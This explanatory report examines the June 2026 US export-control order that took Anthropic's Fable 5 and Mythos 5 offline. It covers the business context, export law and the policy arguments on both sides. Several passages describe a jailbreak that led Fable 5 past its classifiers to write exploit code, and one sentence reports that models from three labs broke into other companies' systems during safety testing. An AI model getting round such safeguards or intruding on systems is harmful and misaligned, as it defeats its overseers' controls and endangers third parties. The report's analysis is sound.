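# Who may use frontier AI: commercial interests and government claims over foreign access

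## Frontier AI as an export, and the powers governments have over it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. American companies build most of them. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini, and all three companies routinely sell abroad. But a model that is good at programming is also good at finding the flaws that attackers use to break into computers, and partly for that reason the US government has begun to claim a say in which foreigners may use the strongest models. Its main tool is export control, a set of legal rules that require a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain foreigners. Officials wrote most of those rules for things that travel, such as machines, chips and technical drawings, but a model that customers use over the internet stays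 where it is.

### How developers sell a model

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these number in the billions and that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. So the developer's first commercial decision is whether to release the weights.

Anthropic does not release its models' weights. It sells hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's servers and the customer sends a request (a prompt) over the internet and receives only the answer. The user never sees the weights, the design of the model or its source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The provider can refuse a customer, change the safeguards or switch the model off at any time, and a change on the server reaches every user at once.

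The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the weights, and anyone may download them and run the model on their own machines. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a very large open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. US firms such as Fireworks already run it for their own customers, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra. Neither Moonshot nor any government can recall those copies.

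Even when a developer hosts a model and keeps the weights private, rivals can copy some of its ability through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Users also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Both problems come up repeatedly in the arguments over foreign access.

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of how AI providers earn their revenue, because in October 2026 the company published its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Most of the revenue comes from usage fees. Customers are charged by the token, a short chunk of text, and the rate is higher for tokens the model returns than for those the customer sends. Sacra lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens in and $20 per million out, and the more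 powerful Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. A long job may require many calls to the model as it reads files and runs tests, so a customer's bill can grow without any new users. Individuals can instead pay a flat monthly subscription, from $20 to $200 for heavy use. Over the first nine months of 2026, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion.

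Much of this trade goes through resellers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude on their cloud services, so a bank that already rents computers from Amazon can buy Claude through the same account. Such partners accounted for about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to a newswire item on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic and supply much of its computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A government that restricts Claude abroad therefore also hurts Amazon and Google, two of the largest companies in the United States, as resellers, suppliers and shareholders.

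### Why developers need the foreign customers

A developer can train a model once and serve it to customers in every country the internet reaches. Each further customer adds only the cost of the computing that answers their prompts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers who paid it $16.28 billion, or about 15 cents of each dollar received. It spent far more on developing future models than on serving customers. A foreign customer is therefore worth about as much as a domestic one, and a developer that loses its foreign market loses a lot of income but saves little.

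Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, and that use per person was higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in the United States, Malay Mail (2025) reported. The foreign share of revenue was much smaller, at about a third in 2025, according to Eastmoney. The two figures are consistent because subscriptions made up less than a fifth of income that year and businesses paid most of the rest. The one-third figure is only a rough estimate, since it comes from a few lines of newswire copy about a prospectus. If it held through the first nine months of 2026, when revenue reached $33.2 billion, foreign customers paid Anthropic about $11 billion in that period.

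Anthropic has already committed to spend much larger sums. A June 2026 draft of its prospectus put planned spending on computing at $518 billion over a decade. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*, 80% of that was in contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay for even if the machines sit idle. By the amended filing of November, the total had grown to about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months of the end of September. Customers have made no such commitment to Anthropic, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in the S-1 (quoted in Kahn).

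The company could probably survive a few weeks without foreign sales, since it held some $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Losing those sales for years would be a more serious problem, because American customers alone seem unlikely to cover commitments on this scale unless American demand grows even faster than it has. Google is probably less exposed, since it can draw on one of the world's largest advertising businesses.

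The US government, by contrast, is a minor customer for Anthropic. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic nonetheless warned investors that the government's attitude towards it could affect its dealings with commercial customers. The government's influence over a frontier developer comes from its power to regulate what the company sells to everyone else.

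### How US export control works

Congress set the present framework in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act, the Commerce Department issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exports with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover physical goods, software and "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list that gives each entry a classification number, which determines the controls that apply, so an exporter starts by classifying the item. Software that its makers have distributed widely falls outside the system because it is already public. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* also describes ordinary scientific research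 as exempt if its results are meant for publication.

The exporter then considers the destination, the recipient and the purpose. The same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. Part 744 of the EAR adds restrictions based on what the buyer will do with the item. One section covers military-intelligence uses by buyers from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. If a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS and may not ship until BIS approves.

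A company can export technology without sending it across a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) define a "deemed export" as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip designer in Texas hires an engineer from India on a work visa and gives her access to its controlled design files, the law treats this as an export of the files to India. The company needs a licence only if sending the files to India would require one, as the trade-law blog International Trade Compliance Update explains. Under a parallel rule on "deemed re-exports", a firm outside the United States that passes controlled US technology to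 an employee from another foreign country may need a licence, as if it had shipped the technology to that country.

The rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the version a computer runs. It also applies only if there has been a "release", and lawyers disagree about whether a model releases anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* defines a "foreign national" as anyone other than a US citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected person, such as a refugee or someone with political asylum. Students, tourists, diplomats and visiting researchers all count, however long they have been in the country. A definition reproduced by Mondaq also includes companies incorporated elsewhere, and foreign governments and their agencies. If someone has two foreign nationalities, the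 one acquired last generally governs. If the person's status is still unclear, the bureau's *Deemed exports* tells companies to ask the bureau, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

An employer can manage this because it sees its engineers' passports when it hires them. An online service with millions of accounts may know a user's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these distinguishes a Brazilian student in Boston from the American at the next desk. Rozenshtein writes that Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality. Such a company can therefore obey a rule that bars a foreign country's residents far more easily than one that bars foreign nationals wherever they are.

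BIS normally changes its controls by issuing a public rule, often after inviting comments. It can act much faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without a public rule. Competitors need not receive the same letter, and customers may learn of it only when the product becomes unavailable. The letter is useful when the danger is urgent and a public notice would tip off the buyer, but nobody outside the government has tested the reasoning before it takes effect.

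### From chips to weights to access

For years, almost all export controls on AI applied to chips. Training and running a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced processors, which are physical objects that customs officers can stop. BIS has used "is informed" letters here too, to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The Biden administration tried to go further in its last days, in January 2025, with the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada and Australia, could buy advanced chips almost without restriction. Most other countries faced a cap, which they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an agreement with the US government. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. Companies from allied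 countries that built above the caps in capped countries also had to keep 75% of their AI computing power in allied countries.

The rule contained the first US restrictions on the export of model weights. They applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, except open-weight models. Nobody could send the weights of a restricted model to the embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in the allied tier could store them, and only in data centres that met strict rules on cybersecurity, buildings and staff. These restrictions covered possession of the weights, so they did not stop a person in Delhi from sending prompts to a model in Virginia.

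Seven Republican senators asked the commerce secretary in April 2025 to withdraw the rule, arguing that it burdened US companies and would push other countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which BIS now called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and promised a simpler replacement. The rescission also cancelled the planned entry for model weights on the BIS control list, as Harvard Law Review notes, so a government that later wanted to restrict a model would need another way to do so.

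On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline for everyone. Until then, Rozenshtein writes, the US government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Five parties now have a stake in how far that power extends. The home government, which for most frontier models is the US government, wants friendly countries to build on American AI and adversaries to go without it. Developers want to sell the same model everywhere, under predictable rules. Their investors want revenue to grow fast enough to cover the computing bills and justify the price they paid for their shares. Foreign users want the best model available, with some assurance that they won't suddenly lose access to it. Foreign governments want the same model for their own firms and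 agencies, but don't want another country to be able to cut them off.

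## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5. The dispute behind it had begun earlier, with a related model that Anthropic had decided not to sell to the public.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

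Attackers could use such a model as easily as defenders, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The programme, Project Glasswing, started with a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Foreign governments and companies soon asked for access too. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of which work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) presents this as the result of several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Some officials saw it differently. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved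 a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more.

One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecoms firm once the government asked, but the episode damaged trust considerably. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, after learning that a foreign entity with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

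President Trump had just signed an executive order that set up a framework for developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that participation was voluntary and that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Anthropic therefore needed no permission to launch a new model on 9 June.

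Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch post, reports that this affects under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners.

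Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards at length. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours trying to break them for a reward, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic conceded that probably nobody can rule out such jailbreaks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. If so, the administration reversed its decision within days.

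Still, anyone in Washington who read Anthropic's posts closely had some reason for unease. On 2 June, the company wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require safeguards that it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built either. A week later it said its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". It did not explain the change. Its engineers may have finished the work during that week, or the first post may have been out of date when it was published.

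### The Amazon report and the letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which resells Claude and owns part of Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 that same week. They found a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

Amazon also told the government about the finding, perhaps by chance. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that on Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models. However, *How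 a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. It gave the company 90 minutes, according to a source familiar with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued his case in tense calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others, but did not persuade them.

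Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time. The company now needed a Commerce Department licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals inside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though export lawyers doubt that it covers a model customers use remotely.

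Reporters who saw copies of the letter described its reasoning differently. Reuters, in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Bloomberg, in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited, which concern civilian technology with intelligence uses. Lutnick seems to have named the harm he feared without giving facts to show it was likely, which would fit both accounts. Anthropic complained that evening that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

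### Why a limit on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for all customers by 10pm that evening, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the shutdown for all customers the "net effect" of the order. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

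The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality, but a false answer might have exposed the company to prosecution. A single corporate account may also serve employees of many nationalities. With criminal penalties possible and no time to build an identity check, Anthropic could be sure of complying only by taking both models offline for everyone.

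The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Without a licence, they could not use a model their company had just released, and Anthropic would presumably have wanted some of them to work on the repair.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, writes that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely, while the company said it had no option. Albergotti is technically right, because the government had ordered a restriction and the company responded by shutting the models down. But Anthropic had almost no alternative that Friday night. With several weeks and a passport check, it might have been able to restore access for American users.

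### What each side said had happened

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, gave the administration's account on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused, saying the jailbreak was not serious, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and denied that the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon had played any part.

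Other officials were harsher. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*). A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

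Anthropic agreed that the bypass existed but called it narrow. On 12 June it said that the flaws it had seen the model find were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, although the company had also reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

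On 30 June Anthropic published the results of its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had allowed only routine defensive work.

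These tests are the best public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was, and they favour Anthropic. If a freely downloadable Chinese model can do everything in the Amazon report, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep those capabilities from Chinese military intelligence. But the tests cover only the examples in that report, so they can't rule out that the same jailbreak would have gotten more help from Fable 5 than from a weaker model on harder targets.

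The administration was probably worried about what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. On this view, a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same hole in a weaker model's because it gives users access to greater capabilities.

Anthropic responds that its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a wide range of requests that are almost certainly innocent. A user who gets past the classifiers in one place will therefore usually get an answer only to an innocent request, and Anthropic counts the Amazon finding as one of these cases. It adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily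 strong. If that is a fair summary of CAISI's view, Lutnick's own experts rated Fable 5's defences more highly than his letter implied.

Officials describe hours of pleading, while Anthropic's source describes a 90-minute ultimatum with no earlier warning. Both could be true of the same Friday, so the two accounts of the alleged refusal differ less than they first appear to. Anthropic could hardly have built and tested a repair in 90 minutes, but it could have withdrawn the model, as it showed that evening. Amodei evidently would not do so voluntarily, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that he resisted requests to pull Fable 5. It is therefore fair to say that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model, but it seems unfair to say that it refused to fix it, since it had only hours to respond.

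The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately lifted that model's cybersecurity safeguards, so its users had nothing to bypass, and it went only to organisations the company had vetted. The earlier dispute over the Glasswing list is a better explanation. One of Albergotti's sources said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls, and that it bars use of its products from within China. The order may well have responded to two separate worries, the jailbreak and who had access to Mythos, though the public argument was mostly about the jailbreak.

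### What the government did not disclose

Outsiders could not settle the dispute because the evidence stayed private. The administration did not say which group it suspected of gaining access to Mythos, how the group had done it, or how officials knew. The public learned what was in the Amazon report mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it sound harmless. Officials also gave no criteria that other developers could use to tell whether their next models would be treated the same way.

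On 18 June, six days after the order, Congressman Sam Liccardo wrote to the Commerce Department about it. His office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks what principled distinctions, if any, the department draws between advanced models, how it evaluates them, and what guidance developers can rely on. It also asks the department to confirm that the legal instrument it used was an "is informed" letter.

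### The security executives' letter

On Sunday 14 June a group of cybersecurity specialists published an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the group, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. By Monday more than 100 people had signed, including some at Adobe and Nvidia. The signatories asked the government to lift the order and to commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks.

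The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many signatories regularly used other models, including open ones, for the same work. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) also quotes their view that Chinese models are "only months behind the best American models". They thought the Chinese government probably had stronger ones in private. They concluded that taking the best tools from defenders without a good reason was dangerous, because attackers would keep using whatever they had.

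The signatories do this work themselves, and their judgement that the abilities were already widespread supports the results of Anthropic's tests. But some had a stake in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, was a Glasswing partner and lost access to Mythos 5 under the order. The letter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's marketing. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model, and it restricted Mythos Preview in April, saying such abilities were exceptional. If the signatories were right, Anthropic had overstated the danger for two months and the government had believed it.

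### Two weeks of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. The talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many experts say no developer knows how to build those. On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore the models and include a joint method for deciding when a jailbreak is dangerous.

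Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials during the talks. Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced the friction, according to people familiar with the talks (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic also had reason to hurry because it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

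Lutnick partly relented on Friday 26 June. He wrote in a letter to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, named in an annex, to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month, so the annex probably restored access for little more than half of them.

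Lutnick's second letter dealt with the problem that had forced the shutdown by letting approved organisations give their foreign employees access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's own foreign staff got it back too. The government now approved employers and let them decide which staff used the model, so nobody had to check users' nationality at log-in. This works for a hundred known institutions but not for a consumer service, and Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version, stayed offline under the original order for a few more days.

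Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Neither he nor Anthropic explained that week what the company had done to satisfy him. Critics called the selection of trusted companies unfair and opaque.

### The terms on which the order ended

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports from his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models and to tell the government about any malicious activity. Anthropic had also made a broader commitment to work with the government on protocols for future models as well as Mythos and Fable. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic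 broke its commitments.

Anthropic described its own commitments in more detail. When a new model advances the frontier in areas that matter to national security, Anthropic will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before a broad release, and will assign staff to help them. It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised research teams to work on priorities shared with the government, a "significant compute allocation" for government testing, and help drafting a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

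Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but Lutnick could now treat a breach as grounds for another order. He announced on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is a striking word because the president had ruled out mandatory licensing four weeks earlier.

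The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in consultation with the government. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and in the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic repeated that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to all jailbreaks. If officials had really insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, they accepted much less. The new classifier also flags customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

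Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale might have prevented much of the confusion of 12 June, when one side saw a national security threat and the other saw a borderline case. But the first criterion suits Anthropic. In the company's own tests, the Amazon finding took users no further than existing tools, so it would score close to zero.

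Fable 5 returned worldwide on Wednesday 1 July, nearly nineteen days after it was taken offline. It was available first on Anthropic's own services, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds were to follow. At the launch, Anthropic had promised subscribers the model at no extra charge until 22 June, but it was offline for most of that period. Anthropic now offered them a shorter period at no extra charge, until 7 July, and limited Fable 5 to half of their weekly allowance.

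Although the licence requirement had gone, by 30 June Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the US organisations approved on 26 June. It was still coordinating with the government over the other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign. A one-line update on 1 July announced that access to both models was restored, but did not mention the foreign partners. On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

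## The case for government control over foreign access

The officials behind the June order never published their full reasons, and much of what they told reporters was about Anthropic's conduct. Their underlying position is stronger than those remarks suggest.

A model that can find and exploit flaws in software is a security asset. Nobody expects an aerospace company to sell advanced sensors to any foreigner who can pay, and a frontier model could do more damage than a sensor if misused. A company is a poor judge of when to withdraw its own model, because it earns money on every prompt. If American banks, hospitals and power companies get the model first, they can repair their systems before attackers have a comparable one. Whether a particular foreign customer is safe may also depend on intelligence that no company will see, so the government must make the final decision.

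### Does the danger justify the control?

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the administration's view of frontier models to the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement. About 40 countries use this pact to coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have models with these abilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company's new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploitation skills, while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) mostly criticizes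 the administration, but it accepts that attackers could use such abilities to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals.

But the comparison fails in one respect, because a sensor sold to a foreign army helps only that army, while foreign use of a model can also protect Americans. If an engineer at a French bank uses a model to find a flaw in a web browser and reports it, the repair also protects Americans who use the same browser. Keeping foreigners away from the model therefore loses the United States some security as well as some sales. OpenAI made a similar point when it complained that limits on access keep the best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them". OpenAI wants to sell to those partners, but it is right that most of them are not attackers. The danger is a good reason to keep the model from some users, but foreign nationality is a very rough way to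 identify them.

Some evidence supports the claim that companies are slow to withdraw a product. Amodei did not take Fable 5 down voluntarily on 12 June, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the release reckless, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Companies also have trouble controlling models they have not yet released. Nolan (2026) reported that by early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing.

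There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market in April, giving up the revenue from a public release. Before previewing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automated attacks on the model's safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Companies seem fairly willing to hold a model back before launch but much less willing to recall it afterwards, when customers rely on it for their work and a withdrawal looks like an admission of fault. If so, the argument about commercial motives supports a review before release more than it supports an emergency order three days after release.

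The government also has its own interest in who gets access. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Officials who want a model for their own work may value it more when rivals abroad can't have it.

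The best practical argument for staggering access is probably that it gives defenders time. A software flaw is most dangerous between the moment an attacker learns of it and the moment users install the repair. If defenders search first, they can close some flaws before any attacker finds them, which is how Project Glasswing was supposed to work. But a model may find flaws far faster than a rural hospital with one IT technician can install repairs, so a month's head start may not provide a month's worth of protection. The head start also lasts only until attackers get a comparable model from somewhere else.

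The argument from time also gives no reason to limit early access to American companies. They depend on foreign suppliers, and a break-in at a European maker of chip-making machines would quickly hurt American AI companies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) observed that the EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. If the purpose is to protect those supply chains, the foreign firms in them should get some of the early access.

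The state can gather intelligence that no private firm can. A company can check a customer's registration papers and bank details, but it can't tap the phones of the customer's real owners. Officials may have known something Anthropic did not about the South Korean telecoms company on the Glasswing list, although the government never showed that they did.

The state may not need to control every foreign customer. Officials can tell a developer not to serve a named company without revealing how they know about it, and the Commerce Department already keeps lists of foreign firms that exporters may not supply without a licence. By one account, such a request had already worked with one telecoms firm. A wider restriction makes more sense if officials know that an adversary is trying to gain access but don't know what name it is using. They may have been in that position in June, but nobody outside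 the government can tell.

It is also unclear whether the agencies can do the job. The Brennan Center writes that the administration had cut a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. It adds that the Treasury, which has a leading role, knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to direct a government-wide response to AI. Officials also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its model reviews for the time being, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The staff cuts and the halt to publication weaken any argument for government control that rests on the state's superior judgement.

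Even some harsh critics accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a model's release, and they argue more about who should check that power. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that a president may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the controls on Anthropic "may have been legitimate". It calls for Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

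### Executive Order 14409

Trump had tried to address part of this in an order he signed on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. The Brennan Center reports that Trump rejected that draft because he was concerned it would stifle innovation, and that Sacks, who had reportedly lobbied against it from outside the government, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

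Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the agencies develop classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides, in consultation with other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for that decision while the model is in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

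Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, although many accounts describe them as a review before public release, and that the order puts no limit on how long those partners may have it to themselves. A model could therefore spend a month with the government and then many more with a small group of approved companies. Just Security raises the possibility that the public might never get it. That is an extreme reading, but nothing in the text rules it out.

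Participation is voluntary, which the Congressional Research Service warns could leave gaps. If the 30 days run out while officials are still testing or disagree with the developer about a repair, the developer can apparently release the model anyway, though few would do so lightly after what happened to Anthropic.

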